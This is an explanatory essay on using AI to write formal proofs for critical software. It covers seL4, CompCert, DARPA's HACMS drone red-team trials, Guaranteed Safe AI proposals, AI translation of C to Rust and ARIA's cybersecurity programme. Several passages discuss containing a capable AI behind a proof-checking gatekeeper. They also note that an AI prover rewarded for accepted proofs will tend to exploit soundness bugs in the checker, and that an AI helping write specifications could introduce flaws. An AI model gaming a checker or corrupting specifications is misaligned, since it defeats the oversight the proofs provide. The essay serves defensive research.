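# Using AI to formally verify critical software as a defence against AI-enabled cyberattack

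## Formal verification before AI could write the proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Some AI safety researchers propose using AI to produce such proofs for critical software, or to rewrite that software in a safer form, so that society can withstand cyberattacks by advanced AI or people using it. The best-known proponents are David "davidad" Dalrymple, the organisation Atlas Computing and others who work on Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach that seeks safety guarantees using a model of the world, a specification and a verifier. They expect AI to make proofs easy to produce. How much difference that would make depends on what a proof guarantees and how much work it took when people had to write it.

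### What a proof covers

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a computer system, and an exploit as an attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access the attacker should not have. It also describes how researchers in 2011 broke into a car using a song file that played normally on a PC but carried extra data that overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory. If a program copies data into it without checking the length, the surplus lands in neighbouring memory, and an attacker who picks the surplus carefully can make the machine run instructions of their choice. This attack fails against a program with memory safety, which never reads or writes memory it should not. The programming language Rust largely enforces memory safety, unlike the older language C.

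The ordinary defences are testing and patching. A tester runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, so no tester can try them all. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that deployed software often has defects in lines that tests did execute, but not with the values that would have exposed the defects. Patching starts only after somebody, possibly an attacker, has found the flaw.

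A proof covers all inputs at once because its reasoning doesn't depend on any particular input. For example, insertion sort goes through a list of numbers and puts each one in its place among those it has already handled. A list of one number is in order, and if the first k numbers are in order, the first k + 1 will be too after the next insertion. This proves, without running the sort, that the result is in order for every list of any length.

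The specification is the precise statement against which one proves the program. Here it is "in order", which means that for any two positions i < j in the output, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list is useless, but one can validly prove that it meets this specification, since an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. Requiring only that the same values appear would still let a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the specification has to require that each value occur equally often in input and output.

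Specifications written by experts can also be met by useless programs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy points out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) meets his definition of "verified" even if it rejects every program it is given. He relies on testing to check that a compiler is useful.

Proofs about real software run to many thousands of lines, too many for a person to check reliably. Engineers therefore write them in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects them mechanically, regardless of who or what wrote them. Isabelle, Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean are built around such a checker. Engineers still have to trust the hardware, the specification and the checker itself, which could contain a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a false claim. Everything that is assumed correct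 rather than proved is called the trusted computing base. In the sorting example, this includes the faulty specification, so no proof against that specification would have revealed the fault.

### What hand-made proofs cost

Two projects from the 2000s set the standard. The first is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything that runs on top. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) began with an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. They proved that a more detailed design conforms to it, and then that the C code conforms to the design. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. The whole proof came to 200,000 lines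 of Isabelle.

Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification started in earnest. Verification exposed 144 more. Most were typos and misreadings of the design, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian laboratory behind the project, also list about 150 bugs in the specification, which suggests that getting the specification right was hard too.

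The essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In the original paper, Klein and colleagues report 2.2 person-years for designing and writing the kernel and about 20 for proving it, or about 22 in total. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that a later project could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group, puts the total at about 25 on its project page. The 9,300 lines are 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, but the group had proved only 7,500 lines of the C. It assumed that the assembly code and the start-up code were correct.

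CompCert, the second project, is Leroy's C compiler. Its proof, written in Coq, shows that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. In his first account, Leroy reports 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years of work. Proof makes up 76% of those lines, and most of the rest is the compiler and the definitions of its languages. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, report 100,000 lines and six person-years. By then the compiler had grown from 14 passes to 20 and produced code for three processor families instead of one.

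There is good independent evidence that the effort made CompCert more reliable. In 2011 a team including John Regehr tested various compilers on randomly generated C programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in the parts nobody had yet proved and in its model of the hardware. In six years of computing time, the team found no case of the proved part generating wrong code.

At 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, a person verifies about 340 lines a year, so 100 million lines would take roughly 290,000 person-years. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Even 5,000 would have needed about 58 years. Using the seL4 paper's own figure of 22 person-years lowers the total to about 240,000. The seL4 team also thought that, with the tools built and the lessons learnt, a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years,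 which lowers it to about 86,000. The estimate is therefore very uncertain, though even the lowest total is hopelessly large.

Multiplying like this assumes that cost follows length, and it mostly follows entanglement. When the seL4 team added an operation that simply bundled existing ones, redoing the proof took less than a week. A different change touched under 5% of the code but broke assumptions all over the kernel, and it cost about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Fisher and colleagues suspect that this is partly why CompCert came cheaper: a compiler is a chain of separate passes, each with a proof of its own, and a microkernel does not come apart that way. (It is also much easier to write down what a correct compiler does.)

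Most of this suggests that 290,000 is too low for software already in use. Nobody wrote that software with proofs in mind, and Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because it is easier to build a program and its proof together. Concurrent programs are even harder to verify, and the 2009 seL4 proof covered only a single processor. Ammann also writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. However, developers can avoid much of this work by leaving most of the code unproved and designing the system so that flaws in that code do less harm.

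### HACMS

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried that from 2012 to 2017 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. Its researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. They experimented on an open one, and engineers then applied the methods to a restricted one. The programme also included automobiles, but Fisher and colleagues mainly describe the aircraft: a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself and has room for two pilots.

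DARPA first hired a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made the aircraft ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere.

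The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They rewrote the flight control and the radio communication in Ivory, a restricted language designed to produce memory-safe C, and ended up with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three things about the whole system:

- It is memory safe.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
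- Any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

The red team came back for another six weeks, again with access to all the source code, and could not break into the drone over the air. A DARPA penetration tester called it "probably" the most secure drone on the planet.

Fisher and colleagues write that the original quadcopter had "no security", so some of that improvement must have come from simply requiring authentication rather than from proof.

 

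The second phase is a cleaner test. The researchers deliberately left unproved software on board, a standard Linux system running a camera application, of the kind real vehicles carry. It ran in one partition on the mission computer and the security-critical code ran in another, with seL4 keeping the two apart. The researchers then gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. In six weeks the team could neither get out of the partition nor disrupt the vehicle's operation. During one flight it destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. Since the attackers already controlled the Linux partition, only the separation stopped them, and seL4's proofs are about that separation.

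Boeing's engineers, most of them without training in formal methods, did the same for the helicopter. In February 2017 it flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

Much of the software on these aircraft had no proof of correctness. Ivory rules out memory errors, but code written in it can still compute the wrong thing, and the helicopter's network component was ordinary C. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they argued only informally from the proved parts to the security of the whole aircraft. The red team's failure is strong evidence for that unproved claim, given the access the team had, but it comes from a few six-week trials.

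The programme also excluded several kinds of attack from the start. It assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to it, although the last phase included malware planted by a maintenance worker or a supplier. Radio jamming was out of scope, and the analysis of the mission computer assumed that the cryptography was strong. An attacker with stolen credentials could presumably have commanded the quadcopter, since the researchers had proved that it would act on properly authenticated commands.

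### seL4 in 2026

People have kept extending the seL4 proofs ever since. Much of the work now happens at Proofcraft, a company whose chief scientist, Gerwin Klein, was first author on the 2009 paper. On 21 August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof of confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, meaning that an application running on seL4 cannot obtain information without authorisation. seL4 already had proofs of functional correctness and of integrity (an application cannot change data without permission) for that architecture. Together the three proofs show that the kernel's code isolates applications from one another, the property HACMS relied on.

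The guarantee depends on assumptions that the seL4 project publishes. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware worked correctly. It later dropped the compiler assumption for an older Arm architecture by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code. The first confidentiality proof, from 2013, applied only to a suitably configured system and did not cover timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Proofcraft does not mention timing channels in its announcement. The company has begun but not finished proving that a system on AArch64 sets itself up correctly when it starts.

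New features still take a long time to prove. In June, Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for the version of seL4 that supports mixed-criticality systems, such as cars, where urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor. That proof took years and so far covers only the RISC-V architecture. In April, the company was still extending the proofs to a multicore configuration that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

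## The proposals of 2023 to 2025

If experts need years to prove one new feature of a small kernel, most software will never get a proof by hand. Between 2023 and 2025 several AI safety researchers argued that AI would soon take over this work. They also thought it urgent, because AI was making attacks cheaper. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI lowers the cost of finding and exploiting flaws.
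2. A proof removes a whole class of flaws, where a patch removes one.
3. Searching for proofs suits AI.
4. A proof checker tests every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

The proponents accept all four claims but lean on different ones.

### Attack and defence

Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* is mainly concerned that AI will make attacks easier. An AI that can spot a flaw may be able to write the exploit and the patch at the same time. The exploit works immediately, but the patch helps only once it is installed on the machines that run the program. Attackers would therefore gain even from an AI equally good at both tasks. Atlas adds that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, and a lack of skill has so far limited how many people can attack.

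Testing is also less useful against such attackers. A program that goes wrong on one input in a billion is reliable enough for ordinary users, who will almost never encounter that input, but an attacker will search for it.

Davidad makes the boldest claim about what proofs can do. In *flexHEG*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he cites HACMS as having shown that software can be "completely free of exploitable bugs". He argues that if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, "the defender just wins" in software. In his view, the mathematics is settled and only labour remains, such as adding drivers for Nvidia chips to seL4 and verifying them. AI should make that labour much cheaper.

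HACMS doesn't fully support davidad's claim, since a red team can fail against software that still has bugs. (Atlas also overstates the result, writing that the red team had physical access, which the programme had mostly ruled out.) A simpler reason to believe davidad is that no attacker, however clever, can find a flaw that doesn't exist. But this holds only for flaws that the specification covers, and only while the hardware works correctly. Davidad is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack.

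In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only safe option. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how.

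This is right in principle, because one could prove a true property by checking every state, but a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states. The shortest proof of a true property can be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that an attack exists. The argument works better as advice to designers, who can choose software with a short proof of safety.

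### Search and checking

Tegmark and Omohundro also give the fullest account of why AI should be good at formal verification. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and a valid one is hard to find because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Checking a given string, however, is quick. They cite a checker for the proof system Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Verification is therefore a search problem in which success is unmistakable, and AI had already overtaken people at other huge searches, such as Go and chess.

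Searching for a proof is much easier if the search can be split. Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, which gives about 1.1 trillion candidates. Somebody who knows which statement the proof reaches halfway can search for two proofs of 20 symbols instead, with about 2.1 million candidates in all. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to work for software because programmers already divide programs into functions and have a rough argument for why each one is correct.

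Someone has to find the intermediate statements in a proof. seL4's 150 invariants are statements of this kind, and they took most of the work. AI would therefore need to be good at guessing useful intermediate statements as well as at searching for proofs, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro hope to use language models that can first reason informally about a program.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple (known as davidad), Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes how such a system might train. One model translates informal mathematics into formal statements and another tries to prove them. Whenever the checker accepts a proof, the prover can learn from it, and if the statement is also useful elsewhere, the translator can learn from it too. People don't have to mark the work. The paper compares a proof to a needle in a haystack because it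 is hard to find but easy to recognise.

Even an unreliable or hostile prover therefore could not get a false proof accepted, provided the checker has no soundness bug. As a further precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the prover only on mathematics and computer science and letting it do nothing but add to a library of formal results. It would then learn little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it.

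Tegmark and Omohundro would sensibly let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. People would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. Tegmark (2025) calls this "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*. By that year, AI could do it for 82% of test problems in Dafny, a language built for verification, but for only 27% in Lean.

Specifications are the weak point of the scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But that statement would have to define every route by which commands can enter or data can leave, and a system that satisfied it would still admit an attacker with a stolen password.

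The difficulty grows when AI helps to write the specification. In one of the eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, an AI replaces old software for cyber defence. It would infer from the old code what the software was meant to do, settle the details with the people who depend on it, and write a verified replacement. If the old code wrongly accepted expired security certificates, the AI could mistake this for intended behaviour, put it in the specification and prove that the new program does the same. The proof checker would accept the proof because it would be valid, so only a person who read the specification closely would catch the mistake.

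### Atlas Computing's tools

Atlas set out to build tools for exactly this work. Evan Miyazono runs the non-profit, which started in October 2023. Atlas Computing launched with two staff and nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the company Protocol Labs. It wanted four kinds of tool, which would:

- draw up a specification from a description in plain language or from existing code
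- help people to understand it, compare it with alternatives and find edge cases
- write a program from it with little or no human input
- prove, or at least give evidence, that the program meets it.

For example, a tool for finding edge cases could show the user that an empty list satisfies the faulty sorting specification before anyone spent time on a proof. The tools would also help with maintenance, because they could write a new program from the old specification when a library that the program relies on changes.

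Atlas claims that AI could bring formal verification into wide use in "years not decades", but its evidence for this speed is about AI writing ordinary code, not proofs. It also cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost roughly twice as much as a comparable unverified system. For seL4, the proof alone took about nine times as much work as writing the kernel, so the ratio varies a lot depending on the project and what one counts.

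By then Davidad, who had worked with Miyazono at Protocol Labs, was directing ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million to spend over four years. The programme, which later changed direction, was meant to use systems such as the British electricity grid to study whether specifications, models and verification could contain far more capable AI. Atlas took no money from ARIA. It worked on prototypes and products that people could use before ARIA's research was finished, hoping those users would later be more ready to adopt the results of that research.

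### Whether real software can have such proofs

Much of the criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI concerns its larger ambitions, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything harmful. Critics accept that AI will help to write proofs about software and that a proof can rule out buffer overflows. They are more doubtful about everything outside the program. Engineers verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail through its own bugs, but a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Someone using an online service also can't tell whether the service is running the verified program.

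Some requirements are hard even to state. To prove that a program never harms other systems, for example, one would have to show that it never sends a database server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. That would require a model of every system the program might contact. This objection matters less for cyber defence, where defenders can protect the database server by verifying the server itself.

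Critics also point out that formal methods have existed for decades and remain rare. Chip makers have strong reasons to use them, since mistakes are very expensive to fix after manufacture, yet they prove only parts of a design and test the rest. One team needed seven and a half hours of computing to prove a single circuit for double-precision division correct. A theoretical worry is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish.

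Omohundro answers that engineers can design their programs to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify every possible program. For example, a program that searches for a solution might need a second or a century, and it may be impossible to prove when the search will end. If the designer adds a time limit and a safe fallback, it is easy to prove that the program always responds in time.

He also argues that a decent programmer already has an argument in mind for why the code is correct, and that formalizing it makes it only four to ten times longer. He thinks code should not run anywhere it could hurt people if its programmer has no such argument. His argument understates the work. The informal argument for a kernel is itself enormous, and seL4 needed more than twenty lines of proof for each line of C.

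Hardware flaws are harder to design around. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, which breaks any proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored. Omohundro's proposal, which would be a research project in its own right, is to model the electrical effect precisely and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns.

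Omohundro's main point is convincing for new software, and it fits the HACMS researchers' advice to build a program and its proof together, but it does little for the C code already in use. He expects a dangerous period in which older systems remain exposed, and he doubts that society will replace systems such as power grid controllers until a disaster forces it to.

### Rewriting C in Rust

A less ambitious plan for old code is to have AI translate it from C into Rust. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after releasing it. A Rust program that tries to read past the end of a buffer stops instead of reading the neighbouring memory. Programmers can lift some of these rules in blocks marked "unsafe", so the full guarantee applies only to safe Rust.

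This guarantee requires no specification or proof, because the rules are the same for every program. For the same reason, it covers much less. The compiler has no information about what the program is for, so it will compile a login function that accepts any password. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed critical systems around the world, was in a library written in Java, another memory-safe language.

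*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes that a non-profit with about $100 million translate 100 million lines of important open-source code this way before 2030. It cites an estimate that about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory flaws. One such flaw was Heartbleed, found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, which had five core developers at the time. Heartbleed affected at least half a million servers.

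The proposal estimates that the project would save $2 billion. This assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each incident costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. To reach $2 billion, the code would have to contain roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines. The savings could be far smaller if the code has fewer vulnerabilities.

The budget shows how much the plan relies on automation. It funds 15 Rust engineers to check translations, at about 1.3 million lines per engineer per year for five years. The seL4 team verified about 340 lines per engineer per year. Nobody can carefully read 1.3 million lines in a year, so the engineers would have to rely on automatic tests to show that each new library behaves like the old one. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that existing tests may not be enough. They also expect attackers to move to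 other weaknesses, and organisations to be slow to install the new versions. They see Rust partly as a step towards full verification, and the budget includes three verification specialists.

### TRACTOR

DARPA was already funding research on translating C to Rust. *Automatically Translating C to Rust* explains that existing tools tended to produce Rust that was unsafe and that no Rust programmer would write. When DARPA (2024) announced its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), it argued that language models might make a new kind of solution possible. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the programme aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write. Research teams combine language models with static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes it as it runs. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating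 Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team from four universities received $5 million.

The most detailed recent results come from Intel. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes a tool that tightly constrains the language model. Ordinary software selects what to translate next and which surrounding code to show the model. The model then translates one function, data structure or global variable at a time from C to Rust, starting with those that the others depend on. A line at the top of each file forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any translation that contains it and the tool tries again. The tool also generates wrappers that let the remaining C code call the new Rust, so the partly translated program can run and, if tests exist, the tool can check each piece before continuing.

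Arvinte and Cornelius ran IDEAS on 80 C projects that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had chosen to evaluate TRACTOR. Each project has 150 to 3,000 lines and uses features of C that make memory errors likely. A translation counted as successful only if it passed all the project's tests.

| Model | Without test results during translation | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
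| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |

These are good results for small programs, and newer models would presumably do better. But some projects had only one test, and passing tests is much weaker evidence than a proof that the two programs always behave the same way.

A larger trial shows what can go wrong without tests. Arvinte and Cornelius used a model to translate a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, and deliberately left out its test suite. The model turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust, which compiled. The help command worked, but others crashed immediately. In one place the translation compared the memory addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents, so it always found them different. The compiler accepted this because comparing addresses is memory-safe. The model had also left several file operations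 as empty stubs.

A developer using an AI coding assistant fixed these faults in eight hours, for about $6.50 in AI fees. The program then completed its benchmark without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository, but these tests left most of the program's behaviour unchecked.

The translation had cost about 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces, or some $2,500 in total. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost a little over $2 million, well within the $5 million that Bradley and Sastry set aside for AI services. Translation is cheap enough for the Great Refactor, but how to check the result remains an open question. AI can help with this. Claude Mythos Preview wrote tests for 68 of the libraries, at about $13 a library. The tests exercised 88% of the code's branches on average, and IDEAS did as well with them as with the expert-written ones. However, none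 of those libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and firmware that accesses hardware directly can't be written entirely in safe Rust.

Recompiling C and C++ programs may take less work than rewriting them in Rust. Fil-C, which Alden (2025) describes, is a compiler that makes these programs memory-safe with few changes to their source code. This avoids translation errors, and the maintainers don't need to learn Rust. Fil-C can build a whole Linux user space (the programs that run outside the kernel), though some of the more complex programs need changes. The compiled programs run slower and use more memory because Fil-C adds checks that happen while the program runs and a garbage collector that reclaims unused memory, whereas Rust does most of its checking before the program runs. Fil-C also had only one active contributor in October 2025, which is a risk for anything critical. But recompiling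 is probably the better choice for an old program that can afford to run slower and has nobody to maintain a Rust version.

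## The programmes that put the idea to the test

Rust and Fil-C deal with memory errors. Proponents also expect AI to make full proofs cheap enough for critical software. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now pays teams to test whether it can, though the programme was not originally set up for cybersecurity.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which would allow a powerful AI to run part of the electricity grid, for example, only if its output came with a proof that it met a safety specification. Davidad hoped that working examples would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. The plan included £18 million for machine-learning research, which ARIA (2025) offered as a single grant to one organisation, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

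ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the grant was meant to fund. When he told colleagues that he would probably turn down every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once. The money went into the programme's toolkit, open-source software that AI agents will use to write and check formal models and proofs.

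Davidad also named his leading idea for a test case, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. The firewall would secure them. He liked software as a test partly because results come quickly. He also expected AI companies to train their models on formal verification tasks, since a model can cheat a set of tests more easily than a proof checker.

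By the time two more of the programme's assumptions failed, Nora Ammann had taken over as director, with davidad staying on as technical adviser. ARIA had thought that developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI off the open market, a hypothesis that Ammann's programme page describes as falsified. In the May 2026 thesis, she adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme therefore aims at "societal resilience", helping society withstand powerful AI whether or not anyone has contained it. ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as the grid and turned to cybersecurity first. Its chief executive is now Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS.

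The new aim is easier to reach because a verified firewall protects whoever installs it, whereas a gatekeeper protects the public only if nearly everyone with a powerful AI uses one. The firewall does nothing about harms that don't involve breaking into a computer.

Ammann also leaves open how far the work depends on AI that behaves well, and asks whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker removes the need to trust an AI's proofs, but it doesn't catch flaws in the specifications, which an AI that helps to write them could introduce.

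### The "pure cyber" claim

ARIA's case for the new direction rests on a narrower version of davidad's claim that "the defender just wins". It covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which Ammann defines in the call for proposals as those that work by sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. The attacker has to find an input that makes the system do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the system may do, and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. On this view, attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software.

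The definition excludes social engineering (such as phishing), misconfigured systems, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels, such as power use or radio emissions that leak secrets. Attackers often get in by these routes. In 2024 an engineer noticed that somebody had planted a back door in xz, a compression library that some SSH servers load. A proof about the SSH server's own code would not have covered the back door.

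ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year and that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of this, so a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion. Both trillion-pound figures are shaky, because the total comes from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion for 2020, which ARIA naively projects to £10 trillion for 2025. The projection is hard to believe because it would be around a tenth of everything the world produces.

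ARIA leaves out phishing, social engineering and supply chains when it calculates the percentage, but doesn't mention misconfiguration, which its definition also excludes. The percentage is based on two annual reports on security breaches, by Google and Verizon, so it may reflect how often attackers get in through software flaws, and not how much damage they do afterwards.

Even if the 30–40% figure is right, it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Suppose the true share is 35%, verified software protects half of the systems concerned, and half of the attackers it stops get in some other way. The damage would then fall by about 9%. The two halves are only illustrative, but incomplete adoption and attackers switching methods are both likely, especially since AI also makes phishing easier.

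The estimate may be too low, because an attacker who tricks an employee into opening a file often still needs a software flaw to get from that employee's computer to anything valuable. Verified isolation could stop the attacker there, as it did when the HACMS red team started from inside the quadcopter's computer. ARIA similarly argues that removing software flaws would let defenders concentrate on everything else.

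The claim also requires proofs that cover the layers below the source code. A compiler can introduce a flaw into correct source code, and a processor can leak data while running a correct program. Ammann wants proofs to extend from source code to the compiled program, then to the processor's instruction set and eventually to the circuits. Each step removes a place to attack, but engineers often lack the formal descriptions they need. For many processors, the instruction set is described only in hundreds of pages of prose, and engineers discover its ambiguities when two implementations behave differently.

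### The £20 million call

ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent red team at £2 million to £3 million. A typical blue team would have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is around half of the grant. Most of seL4's budget went on people, so the share ARIA allows for computing shows how much of the labour it expects AI to do.

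ARIA prefers targets that an attacker must pass through, such as a gateway, or that many other systems rely on, such as a cryptographic library. Applicants must state what they will prove and what they will assume, and show how the result could be used in practice. The list of targets includes proof checkers. An AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted will tend to find any soundness bug in the checker, so ARIA wants a checker whose own code has been proved correct.

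The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the teams study its report and agree on the next target with ARIA. Short cycles let ARIA raise its ambitions as AI improves and give it regular evidence on whether the specifications leave anything out.

ARIA's attackers will have one week, compared with six for the HACMS red team. They can watch the blue teams throughout the build and will have AI to help them, which makes up for some of the difference. However, the call expected them to deal with three to five teams at once, and Ammann now lists eight funded projects. A week without a successful attack would therefore be weaker evidence than the HACMS result.

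The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight blue teams at the advertised rate would cost at least £20 million before ARIA paid the red team, so ARIA has presumably found more money or made some smaller grants. It is still looking for teams through what Ammann describes as a rolling call with quarterly reviews, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as a recent cut-off. Under the original timetable, the first cycle ran from 1 September to late October, so by early December the red team would have had one week with each of the first systems.

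#### An SSH server, worked through

One of ARIA's example targets is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to other machines. A flaw in an SSH server can give an attacker complete control of the machine it runs on. Ammann assumes an attacker who has no account and can send the server any bytes.

In a normal login, the two machines first agree on encryption keys, then the user proves who they are, and then the server opens a session. The server has to track how far each connection has got, and an attacker will try to disrupt this tracking. They might send the message that announces a successful login, which only the server should send, to try to bypass the password check. They might also exploit timing, as in regreSSHion, a flaw researchers found in 2024, where a login timeout could interrupt the server while its memory was in an inconsistent state.

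The team would have to prove roughly the following:

- The server either processes an input as the SSH standard prescribes or rejects it.
- Malformed input never causes a memory error.
- A connection moves from one stage to the next only in ways the standard allows, even if a timeout or another event interrupts the server.
- The server opens a session only after an authorised user has completed a valid login.

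The third property rules out the forged message, and together with the second it should rule out flaws like regreSSHion. Testers would struggle to rule out such flaws because the interruption has to come at exactly the wrong instant, and there are too many instants to try.

The proof would assume that the cryptographic routines and the operating system's kernel are correct. The first assumption is fairly safe because verified cryptographic libraries already exist. The second is less safe because many SSH servers run on Linux, and Claude Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. Someone with a legitimate account could still log in and exploit such a flaw.

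The proof also doesn't cover whether the right people are authorised. If an administrator forgets to remove a former employee's key, the verified server will still let that person in, as its specification requires.

A team can start with the code that handles messages up to the login and work towards a complete server that administrators could install in place of their current one. According to Ammann, nobody had yet covered even the message handling, the login and the timing in a single machine-checked proof.

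### HighVoltage and other efforts

ARIA's teams can mostly write new software with a proof in mind, whereas HighVoltage tests the idea on code that people already use. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a joint project of Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, and the AI company Math, Inc. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, a research organisation, conceived and funded the project.

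HighVoltage is about WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between machines across the internet. Companies use it for private networks, and some industrial control systems rely on it too. Two machines begin a connection with a handshake, in which they confirm each other's identity and agree on keys. Researchers had already proved security properties of the handshake protocol, but code that implements a protocol can depart from it. HighVoltage deals with the roughly 1,200 lines of code that carry out the handshake in the Linux kernel.

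Both companies want to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory safe, but they take different approaches. Galois combines language models with VST, an established set of tools for verifying C in Rocq. Math, Inc. works in Lean, where the tools for verifying C are newer, and expects to improve them along the way.

At seL4's rate of 340 lines per person-year, 1,200 lines would take about three and a half person-years to verify. Galois hopes to do it in days or weeks, on the kind of code that the HACMS researchers advised against verifying. Galois would also count a detailed account of what went wrong as a success. Such an account would be useful to researchers, but it would be evidence against the claim that AI can already verify such code quickly.

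A finished proof would still cover a very small part of Linux. The kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and its parts are not isolated from one another as programs on seL4 are, so a faulty driver could overwrite the memory that holds WireGuard's keys even if the handshake code is correct.

The Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project aims to verify the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app with a great many users and fairly clear secrecy requirements. DARPA's PROVERS programme is developing tools that ordinary engineers can use in their daily work to keep proofs up to date when code changes. This matters because one awkward change to seL4 took a person-year of proof work.

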